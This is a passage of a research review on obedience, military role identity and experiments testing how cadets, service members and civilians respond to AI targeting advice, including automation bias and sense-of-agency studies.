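The best-known experiments on people who harm others in an assigned role are Stanley Milgram's, from the early 1960s. Volunteers at Yale played a "teacher" and gave what they believed were electric shocks to another man, who was an actor, each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The fake shocks went up in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The actor demanded to be let out at 150 volts and screamed at 285. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with up to four scripted prompts. In the most famous version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

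In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram argued that people who obey come to see themselves as tools of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible for what they do. He called this the agentic state and thought it would be much the same in the control room of a nuclear missile site. He also noticed that volunteers became absorbed in the technical side of the task. They read out the word pairs with great care and left the morality to the experimenter, a little like an operator who monitors the equipment.

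Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that Milgram misread his results. On their account, which they call engaged followership, people continued because they identified with the scientific project and believed it was worth the unpleasantness. As evidence, they note that volunteers tended to carry on when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said they had no choice. If the volunteers had become mere instruments, they should have responded best to a direct order.

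*Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports that full obedience dropped to 48% when Milgram moved his study to commercial premises and to 20% when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. In the paper's own online experiments, people picked insulting adjectives for 30 groups in photographs, beginning with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family in a park. In two studies, people continued for longer when they thought they were helping neuroscience than when they thought they were helping social science, which the researchers expected them to find less scientific. The effect did not appear in a third study. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, which is possible, but this explanation also lets them keep their hypothesis.

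Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend the theory of the agentic state. They argue that volunteers rebelled at the last prompt because the experimenter had promised that they could leave at any time, and that a polite request from a professor can work as an order. They also cite a newer study in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were taking part in commercial marketing research. Finally, they point out that in the data Haslam and Reicher rely on, experts judged that volunteers in one of the main versions of Milgram's experiment would identify more with the victim than with the experimenter, yet 62.5% of those volunteers obeyed to the end.

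One of Milgram's results is also hard to reconcile with the agentic state, in which people supposedly stop feeling responsible. He asked volunteers afterwards to divide up responsibility for the man's suffering. Those who had refused to continue assigned most of it to themselves, while those who had obeyed assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the obedient volunteers may have felt differently while they were pressing the switches.

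Grzyb and Dolinski also tested whether the content of a role matters. They noticed that Milgram's "teachers" never taught anybody and were really examiners. So they had 40 people act as examiners and another 40 spend eight minutes teaching the learner syllables before testing him. The procedure was milder than Milgram's and stopped at 150 volts for both groups. Four examiners refused to finish, compared with nine teachers. With so few refusals, that difference could easily be due to chance, and a Bayesian analysis leaned towards no difference. However, the teachers needed more prompting to continue, and this difference was statistically significant. A few minutes in a different role may therefore have made people more reluctant to cause harm, though perhaps they had just come to like the learner.

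Both accounts may be right about some people, and they suggest different remedies. If an operator approves a doubtful strike because they feel like somebody else's instrument, making them feel responsible should help. It would do little to change the decisions of an engaged follower, who may already feel responsible and proud of the work. Commanders would instead have to change what they present as serving the cause, for instance by treating a well-founded refusal as a contribution to the mission.

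Interviews with Milgram's volunteers suggest another explanation. Birney and colleagues report that only 11 of 46 said, without prompting, that they continued because the experiment was important. Haslam and Reicher acknowledge in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that many participants instead said they trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, but maintain that this is consistent with engaged followership. In the terms used for operators, it looks more like deference. An operator might likewise assume that the military would never field software that marks farmers as fighters.

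Defying someone in person is also awkward. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of the versions of Milgram's experiment, which found that an average of about 55% of volunteers went to the end when stopping meant confronting the experimenter, and about 11% when it didn't. An operator who can quietly press "reject" may therefore behave very differently from one who has to tell a colonel that the target is wrong, even if both have the same role identity.

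Haslam and Reicher's BBC Prison Study shows that identifying strongly with a group can give people the confidence to resist authority or to seize it. They randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and the men did not automatically take on their roles. The prisoners came to identify strongly with one another, which helped them challenge the guards and set up a more equal system. Later, another committed group formed and plotted to impose a harsher hierarchy than the original one.

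A strong professional identity can produce compliance as well as refusal, because it makes people try harder to live up to their standard, whatever that standard is. A highly committed operator who believes that professionals question bad targets will probably stop the strike on the farm track. An equally committed operator who believes that professionals don't let the team down may be the least likely person in the unit to object.

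The analogy with Milgram has limits. His volunteers could hear that they were hurting an innocent man, while the operator in the farm track example isn't sure who the man is. The volunteers also took instructions from a person. Nobody identifies with targeting software in quite the way a volunteer might identify with a professor, so any followership would have to be directed at the people behind the software, such as the unit that relies on it.

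### What is known about military identities

No published study appears to have measured role identity among people who oversee autonomous weapons. The most closely related material covers how future officers think about their profession, whether drone crews count as warriors, how one army talks about oversight, and how officers describe their own mistakes.

Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2022), in *What Makes a Military Professional?*, studied professional norms among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Brooks told Military Times that they wanted to see how officers pick up these norms early in their careers (*First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns*, 2020). *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), apparently an early version of the work, describes a survey of 1,470 cadets. Samuel Huntington pictured the officer as an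 apolitical expert in violence, while Morris Janowitz pictured someone who stays closer to civilian society. The cadets didn't hold consistently to any single model.

The researchers used a list experiment to get honest answers on sensitive subjects. Usually, some respondents see a list of harmless statements and others see the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to the sensitive view, but the difference between the two groups' averages shows how common it is. The method would suit operators, who may not want to tell a researcher that they approve strikes they doubt.

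The cadet survey was about officers' relations with politicians and the public. *Following Orders or Following the Oath?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2024) followed up on the same subject, focusing on commitment to the Constitution and to staying out of party politics. Both suggest that "professional" has no single agreed meaning even at an academy that exists to teach it, so telling operators to act professionally leaves much of what they should do undefined. Neither shows what a cadet would do about a doubtful target.

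A survey of cadets by the political scientist Andrew Bell comes closer to targeting decisions. Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* illustrates the problem with the example of an enemy outpost next to a family's house. An airstrike would destroy the outpost and keep the troops safe, but might kill the family. Sending in troops would spare the family but endanger the troops. Doing nothing would protect both but leave the outpost in place. Training in restraint is meant to make officers consider the family at all, and the article concludes that the US Army does this "fairly well — sort of" with its cadets.

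Drone crews have had to argue about whether they are warriors. In February 2013 the Pentagon created a medal for drone and cyber operators that ranked above the Bronze Star. Veterans' groups objected to honouring people who had faced no danger above people who had, and a new defence secretary cancelled the medal two months later. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, also thinks the missing danger matters, but because personal risk used to make killing feel grave, and without it militaries have to rely more on discipline. Filler rejects the idea that drone crews are emotionally detached, since watching someone for hours can create a kind of intimacy.

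If Burke's model applies to this dispute, a drone pilot who feels like a warrior but thinks other soldiers see a gamer will try to fix the mismatch by acting more like a warrior. That could mean pushing for strikes, but it could equally mean being strict about whom to kill, if the pilot believes this separates a warrior from a killer. A pilot who gives up on being a warrior might settle for being a technician. The dispute over medals is evidence about status, but it doesn't show which of these responses occurs.

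Military tradition holds commanders responsible for what happens under their command. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when the crew negligently causes a collision. The navy still relieves the captain of command, because responsibility comes with the position. Filler argues that commanders keep this responsibility when they delegate to a machine, and warns that leaders may be tempted to use its output as moral cover. Operators, however, may conclude that if the commander answers for everything, mistakes are the commander's problem rather than theirs.

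In *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) studied the Dutch army by analysing three policy documents and interviewing eleven people with operational, legal or technical jobs connected to the military. Schipper found that the laws of war and clear lines of responsibility are deeply rooted in the army's culture, which seems well suited to operators who see their job as answering for lawful force. But autonomous weapons were also found to strain this culture in the legal review before use, in the delegation of targeting decisions and in holding people to account afterwards. Eleven interviews can't show how common any attitude is, and the study was designed to test a framework for oversight, not to find out how operators see themselves.

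Policy wording can shape a role. Schipper quotes a definition from two Dutch advisory councils, in which an autonomous weapon is one that people decide to deploy knowing they cannot stop the attack once it has begun. Under that definition, nobody is on the loop. The human's job ends at launch, so an officer trained on the definition would have no reason to develop a standard for intervening later.

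In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as an officer with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains when snipers reported enemy movement. The machine-gun team confirmed it, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, then heard a panicked radio call. They had fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

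Ramos clearly had the role identity that advocates of human control hope for, and it didn't prevent the mistake. Identity can help only when an operator has a doubt to act on, and Ramos had none because every source agreed. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting machines make the decision. Machine targeting played no part in the incident, and he was writing seventeen years later, for an article arguing that people should keep control of lethal decisions. His account is therefore better evidence of how an officer believes one should take responsibility for a mistake than of how operators behave before making one.

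Researchers could use identity theorists' existing methods to measure how operators see their job. Stets and Serpe describe asking people in a role which qualities matter to them, then having them rate themselves on scales between opposites. For operators, one scale might run from "questions targets" to "keeps targets moving". Asking how readily they would mention the role to a stranger measures salience, and asking how much they would miss the people they know through it measures commitment. The same operators could then do a targeting task in which the software makes known errors. If Burke is right, those who see themselves as questioning targets should stop more of the strikes they doubt than those who see themselves as keeping targets moving, and the difference between the two groups should be largest among the most committed operators.

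## Experiments on whether military personnel follow machine targeting

No experiment has grouped operators by how they see their job and then tested them with a machine that makes mistakes. Several teams have tested how cadets, serving personnel and civilians respond to a machine's advice, and their results seem to conflict. Civilians abandoned their own judgement most of the time when a robot giving random advice disagreed with them, while West Point cadets seldom did so in a different task. Australian officer trainees made much the same decisions with a machine's labels as without them. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from people.

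The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. An experiment can reveal compliance only if participants commit to a judgement before they see a machine recommendation that contradicts it. Some teams asked for that judgement, but others recorded only whether participants fired or approved a strike.

### Disagreeing with a machine about what is in the picture

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put civilians in a simulated drone war. Each participant saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second per image. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then gave its own answer, which was random and so disagreed with the participant's about half the time.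 The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% of the time in the second (423 people, online). When it agreed, they almost never changed. In the first experiment, 72.1% of initial answers were right, but only 53.8% of final answers were right after a disagreement. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants changed their identification 67.9% of the time when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% of the time when the disagreement came from a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

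Holbrook and colleagues asked for the final identification and the firing decision separately, which allows a rough check for compliance. A participant who still thought the image showed civilians, but fired because the robot disagreed, would have complied. When the robot disagreed in the first experiment, participants changed their initial identification in 58.3% of cases and made a firing decision that went against it in 61.9%. In the second experiment, the figures were 67.3% and 66.7%. The two rates are close in both experiments, so most people who acted on the robot's view seem to have adopted it first, which looks more like deference than compliance. The averages could still hide some compliance, because participants who changed their answer to "enemy" but did not fire would offset it.

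Participants had little chance of discovering that deferring to the robot was a mistake. The robot had told them it could make errors, but nobody told them who had been right in earlier rounds. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Deferring makes sense for someone who believes the robot is better at the task, but participants gave these ratings afterwards and may also have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it. Participants also deferred more when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer were initially 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

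Cadets did better in a task where they could check the answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians had all attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

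The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the aircraft's features were visible enough to identify it. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Both rates are low partly because the AI was right in about half the trials, when nobody could be misled. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. In that model, cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

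Even the higher rates understate how often people gave up a correct judgement, because they include trials in which the participant had already misidentified the aircraft and the AI made the same mistake. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they were equally accurate in the easier rounds, they were right in about 199 of the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, and changed their answer in 20 of those, or about 10%. The same calculation for civilians, who got 52% right in practice, gives about 35%. These are rough estimates, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

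The results on algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, need similar care. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets against bad advice doesn't make them readier to take good advice. But the number of trials suggests that these figures include everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, even if it was already right. On the same rough assumption about accuracy, cadets already agreed with the AI in about 199 of their 229 "rejections", which leaves about 30 real rejections in 59 disagreements, or about half. For civilians the estimate is about four-fifths. If these estimates are roughly right, cadets were better than civilians at accepting good corrections as well as at resisting bad ones.

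Cadets also switched more often when they were told the adviser was well tested. According to the paper's text, they switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers said the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference (6.5% against 6.1%). The text gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but a summary table gives 14% and 23%. The researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. They see the cadets' response to the testing claim as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system, but an operator who responded the same way to claims about an overrated product would trust it too much.

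### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The situation was similar to the one on the farm track, where the operator sees the software's label while still looking at the man. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, a person appeared near the colleagues carrying either a weapon or a harmless object. The trainee could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run on. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

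Some clips had labels like those from real object-recognition software, and the researchers deliberately made some of them wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with clear video, trainees were correct 78.6% of the time with right labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong labels.

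The researchers suspected that the video was so clear that nobody needed the labels. After testing 54 trainees, they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 more. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. With only 27 people in the second round, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. For a man in uniform holding a rifle in the blurred video, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was about 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even a gap that large was not statistically significant.

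One of the harmless objects was an unusually shaped camera, and the clips showing it are the closest any of the experiments comes to the spade. According to the model's estimates, when the label was wrong and the video was clear, trainees made the correct decision about 94% of the time if a man in uniform carried a rifle. If he carried the camera, they were correct 32% of the time, which means they shot him about two times out of three. With blurred video, they shot him about four times out of five. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions about the man with the camera.

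Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees tended to hesitate before firing. They report that, with clear video, trainees were correct 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire but only 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. That is hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. The percentages make more sense as the shares of decisions to hold fire and decisions to fire that were correct. On that reading, decisions to hold fire were almost always right, but nearly a third of the shots hit somebody harmless, which would mean the trainees were too quick to shoot.

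Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees ignored the labels partly because the briefing warned that some would be wrong, and partly because people prefer what they can see for themselves. The trainees overwhelmingly felt they had made the right decision, even when they hadn't, and were more confident with the blurred video than with the clear one. Only four of the 81 had been in combat and ten had operated a remote weapon, while 68 had played shooting games.

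Nobody asked the trainees what they saw before the label appeared, so this experiment does not show how people handle a conflict between a machine and their own judgement. A trainee who shot the man with the camera despite a correct label may have noticed the label and rejected it, or may never have read it.

### Approving strikes, and what explanations do

The largest experiments with military personnel tested approval. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The project's web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a design in which participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target.

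Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from people than when it came from machines. This gap disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that the gap was especially large when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians or their property, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias (relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants). Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

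The researchers call the lower approval of AI-sourced strikes algorithm aversion. The comparison shows that the source affected approval, but not which approval rate was right. Personnel may have trusted the software too little or the human analysts too much. As a hypothetical example, if a fair reading of the intelligence justified approving half of the strikes, and participants approved 50% from the AI and 60% from analysts, their only mistake would be trusting the analysts too much. The same problem applies to any experiment that compares two sources without a correct answer to measure them against.

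It is also unclear whether participants approved strikes they doubted. Somebody who read the AI's intelligence and approved may have found it convincing.

The second experiment added features meant to explain the AI's recommendation. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) who summarised the paper describes them as three pieces of source data for each strike. According to the paper's abstract, the features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, objects that an operator can't tell what the software has left out.

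Explanations could help the operator in the farm-track example judge the recommendation, or they could just make the software more persuasive. If the software shows that it marked the man because of a long object in his hands, the operator can look at the object again and remember that it is planting season. If it shows instead that his phone has been in contact with a known fighter, the operator has another reason to approve but no way to check it in twenty seconds. Both explanations would probably raise approval rates, but the phone record would raise them just as much if the phone belonged to somebody else. The fact that the gap closed in the Israeli study is therefore good evidence that explanations increase trust, but weaker evidence that they help operators decide which recommendations to trust. A better test would attach equally detailed explanations to good and bad recommendations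 and measure whether approval rose only for the good ones.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review from outside the military, by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations of AI output can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that worked best got people to verify the output themselves.

Paul Lushenko has studied trust more directly by surveying US service members. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey experiment in which he varied nine features of military AI, including how the military uses it, for what outcomes and with what oversight, and measured service members' willingness to work with it. Varying many features at once lets a researcher estimate how much each one, such as close human supervision, affects that willingness. According to Kahn and colleagues, related work by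 Lushenko, some of it with Robert Sparrow, found that some military respondents trust AI in theory but take a "conservative" view of how militaries should use and oversee it.

This research is about willingness, and no machine contradicts the respondents. People's attitudes to AI may not reveal much about what they do when a machine disagrees with them. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. Yet participants' scores on a set of questions about their attitudes to AI didn't predict whether they followed its wrong advice.

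### Advice about whose lives to risk

An operator can also disagree with a machine's advice because of values. The operator may accept the software's finding that the man on the farm track has a rifle, but disagree with its recommendation on whether killing him is worth the risk to the people in the house. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about such value judgements with 62 US military cadets. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a humanoid robot and 21 a human.

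At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical war and chose among five options. At one extreme, all the soldiers died, all the civilians lived and total deaths came to about 6 million. At the other, all the civilians died, all the soldiers lived and the total was about 4 million. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and the cadet chose again. Next, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

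Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, and 28 of those changed it again after the second. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer. Among cadets advised by the robot, 49% changed their answer, compared with 48% of those advised by the human. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their original one.

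The cadets were often scathing about the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the robot swayed them about as often as the human did, which is another reason to be wary of what personnel say about trust. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked to think again. Everyone also received the recommendations in the same order. Cadets may have moved back towards protecting civilians because the second recommendation persuaded them, or because it gave them an excuse to return to what they had thought all along. The cadets were also making a hypothetical choice involving millions of deaths, which is very different from approving one strike.

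The cadets' explanations of their choices are the closest the experiment comes to evidence about role identity. Some cadets wrote that soldiers had a duty to bear the risks of war because they had "signed up to fight". Nine cadets gave reasons of this kind after the first recommendation and 18 after the second, though the increase was not statistically significant. These cadets used a standard of conduct for soldiers to justify putting civilians ahead of their own side, so a strong military identity does not have to mean favouring comrades. But the cadets wrote their explanations after choosing, and the researchers had not measured their identities beforehand. Some may have chosen as they did because they hated the idea of killing civilians, and only afterwards explained the choice as a soldier's duty.

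### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results may not really conflict.

| Study | Participants | Own judgement first? | What they could check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians in two experiments | Yes | Only their memory | Changed their identification in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes | The aircraft's visible features | Followed wrong AI advice 8% (cadets) and 18% (civilians) of the time |
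| Dobos and colleagues | 81 officer trainees | No | The video, sometimes blurred | Labels had no significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | No | The intelligence supplied | Approved strikes less readily when AI was the source |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | Yes, on a moral question | No factual answer to check | 48% changed their choice after the first advice |

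Compliance probably depended a good deal on what participants could see for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues removed the evidence before asking the question, so participants had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's advice. Kahn and colleagues based their main comparison on rounds in which the answer was on the screen. They excluded the harder rounds, in which one of the aircraft's features was hidden, because participants could not verify the advice. That makes sense for measuring error, but air defence operators mostly see symbols, so their situation may be closer to the excluded rounds.

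How uncertain people feel matters separately from the quality of their evidence. The Australian trainees had worse evidence in the blurred clips but felt more confident, and the labels still had no significant effect. Holbrook's participants were just over 50% confident on average, and those with the most doubt deferred to the machine most often. People should, to some extent, defer more when they are in doubt, but operators don't always know when their judgement is poor. The trainees who shot the man with the camera were confident, while many of Holbrook's participants gave up correct answers because they doubted them.

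Dobos and colleagues warned their trainees that labels could be wrong, and the labels made no detectable difference. The warning does not fully explain this result, because Holbrook's robot also introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs, and they still followed it more often than not. A warning may help only people who have something else to rely on. It may also do harm if people start to ignore correct labels as well as wrong ones.

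The stakes the researchers described may also have affected people's decisions in different ways. The Israeli personnel became warier of AI intelligence when a strike threatened more civilians. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and people who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their decision than people who had first identified enemies. The Australian trainees, whose job was to protect colleagues visible on the screen, shot readily. This fits the idea that an operator who sees the job as protecting comrades will strike at a possible rifle, but doesn't confirm it, because no trainees watched the same clips with a different job.

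None of these participants faced real pressure from a commander. A cadet who kept an answer against the AI's advice did not delay a mission, displease a superior or endanger a patrol. The West Point cadets earned a little course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of their answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this with teams. Military personnel could therefore be wary of AI in a survey and still give the very fast approvals that journalists have reported from Gaza.

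All the targeting experiments asked participants to make a decision in each round, and none had a machine that would fire unless somebody stopped it. The aircraft experiment could detect errors of commission but not errors of omission, which may be the main danger for an operator on the loop.

### What explains the difference between cadets and civilians

Only one of the experiments compares military participants with civilians on the same task, and the two groups differed in much more than their profession. It therefore does not establish that the cadets performed better because they saw themselves as professionals.

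The most obvious difference between the cadets and the civilians is skill. In practice rounds with two possible answers, the cadets were right three times out of four, while the civilians were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The civilians therefore had less reason to trust their own judgement over the advice. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the civilians'. But five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed its whole effect.

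Knowledge of AI is another possible explanation. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on a short test of it, and 59% of them had a science or engineering education, compared with 36% of the civilians. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was leadership with humans and machines on the battlefield. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the result, but say they can't prove it. Their model gives the idea little support, because a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the model controlled for group. General training in making decisions under pressure might have helped the cadets instead, but the researchers did not measure it.

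West Point also selects its students, and may admit people who are already more careful or harder to sway. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited. Their course director sent the invitation, so some may have taken the task more seriously than people filling in an online survey. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, when most people had less experience of AI. Knowing about technology might affect whether someone believes an AI, although identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on it, as the researchers argue.

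The other experiments count against a general military resistance to machines. Nearly half of the cadets who worked with an assistant for three months changed a moral choice on its advice. Among civilians, the task seems to matter a great deal. They deferred to the machine in 58% to 67% of disagreements over remembered images, but by the rough estimate above they gave up a correct identification of an aircraft only about 35% of the time. These figures aren't exactly comparable, since the first range includes disagreements in which the civilian was wrong. Still, the gap between the tasks is about as large as the estimated gap between cadets and civilians on the aircraft task, so an operator's display may matter as much as who the operator is.

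Researchers could separate the effect of role from the effects of skill and training by randomly assigning roles within a unit. They would tell half the participants that their job is to catch the software's mistakes, and the other half that their job is to process targets without delay. If the first group stopped more of the strikes they doubted, the assigned role would be the likely cause. But a short briefing is a weak substitute for an identity built over years in a unit, so finding no difference would not show that identity is unimportant.

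## What makes operators feel responsible, and what that changes

Giving an operator the job of catching the software's mistakes may work partly by making that person feel responsible for them. Psychologists have studied two experiences that could matter here. Sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Felt responsibility is how far a person says they are answerable for an outcome. The two don't always occur together. An operator who approves the strike on the farm track because a colonel insists might feel little sense of agency when pressing the button, yet accept responsibility for the man's death afterwards.

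Most of the military evidence comes from a group of researchers in Belgium, who usually had participants give electric shocks to a stranger. Only two of their experiments involved a machine.

### Timing the gap between a key press and a tone

Researchers usually measure sense of agency indirectly, because people like to take credit for good results and tend to say what others expect of them. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimates the delay. In earlier research, people judged the delay to be shorter when they moved voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made them move. Psychologists call this shortening intentional binding and take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

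*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) compared this measure with participants' own ratings of responsibility. Women in groups of three took turns as a commander, an agent and a "victim". The agent could give the victim a painful shock for an extra five cents. When agents chose freely, they estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average and rated their responsibility at 89%. When they followed the commander's orders, the estimate rose to 487 milliseconds and the rating fell to 41%, so the two measures were consistent.

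The measures gave different results for commanders. Commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5% when they gave the orders, but their estimates were about the same as when they only watched (477 and 475 milliseconds). Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders know they ought to feel responsible and so say that they do. But the commanders gave spoken orders and pressed nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that the shortening of estimates may depend on signals from the body's movement. If so, long estimates don't show that commanders lacked a sense of authorship.

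Other features of the method leave room for dispute. An order adds an event before the key press and leaves the person one option instead of two, and either change might alter the estimate. Later experiments that included an instruction in both conditions still found longer estimates under orders, which makes the extra event a less likely explanation. Estimates could also shift with attention, or with how strongly the key press seems to cause the tone. The method also needs an action to time. An operator on the loop who lets a weapon fire hasn't pressed anything, so the method can't measure that operator's sense of agency over the death.

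### Orders, rank and officer training

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used the same method to compare military personnel with civilians. Participants took turns giving and receiving real shocks, sometimes choosing freely and sometimes following the experimenter's orders. In the first study, 39 civilian students showed less agency under orders than in free choice. The 38 junior cadets, in their first year at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, showed no such difference. It didn't matter whether the experimenter was an officer in uniform or a scientist in civilian clothes.

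The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years. Junior cadets and privates again showed no difference in agency between orders and free choice. Senior cadets, like the civilians in the first study, showed less agency under orders.

The junior cadets also scored lower on agency than civilians when both were free to choose. Caspar and colleagues conclude that regularly following orders can make free choices feel like obedience, and that officer training may reverse this by teaching people to answer for what they do.

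The scoring method makes the first conclusion less secure. The researchers subtracted each person's average estimate from that person's individual estimates, because people use the scale differently. This removes most of the information about whether someone's estimates were long or short overall. Cadets who had a strong sense of agency both when choosing freely and when following orders could therefore score much like cadets who had a weak one in both cases. The results show fairly clearly that orders made less difference to junior cadets, but not that junior cadets felt less agency when they chose freely.

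The senior cadets' results could reflect selection, if people with a strong sense of agency are more likely to stay in the army. Caspar and colleagues checked this by comparing junior cadets who later left with those who stayed. Those who stayed had a weaker sense of agency, which is the opposite of what selection would produce.

This comparison doesn't establish that training caused the difference. The researchers tested the first group of junior cadets at the start of their course, when the academy had had little time to change them. Those cadets were also about three years younger than the civilians. The researchers looked for personality traits that might explain the results and found no convincing link, but they may not have measured the right ones. Privates and senior cadets differed in education as well as training. The gap between junior and senior cadets when they chose freely wasn't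 statistically significant, and the researchers didn't follow the same cadets for five years.

The team also recorded the brain's electrical response to the tone, as a sign of how fully people process the results of their actions. Orders weakened this response in civilians and junior cadets. It was strong in senior cadets and weak in privates, whether or not they were under orders. Officer training therefore seems to protect the brain response from the effect of orders but not the time estimates, which still lengthened under orders in senior cadets.

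Almost nobody in these studies disobeyed, so they can't show whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse.

### Cadets who could refuse to give a shock

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, got people to refuse orders by telling them that they could. They tested 53 officer cadets in a brain scanner and compared them with 56 civilians who had done the same task earlier. Each participant watched live video of a stranger's hand. In each of two runs, a voice told the participant to give a shock 80 times and to withhold one 40 times. Participants earned five cents for each shock they gave. The shocks made the hand twitch, but participants didn't know that they were painless or that the stranger worked for the researchers.

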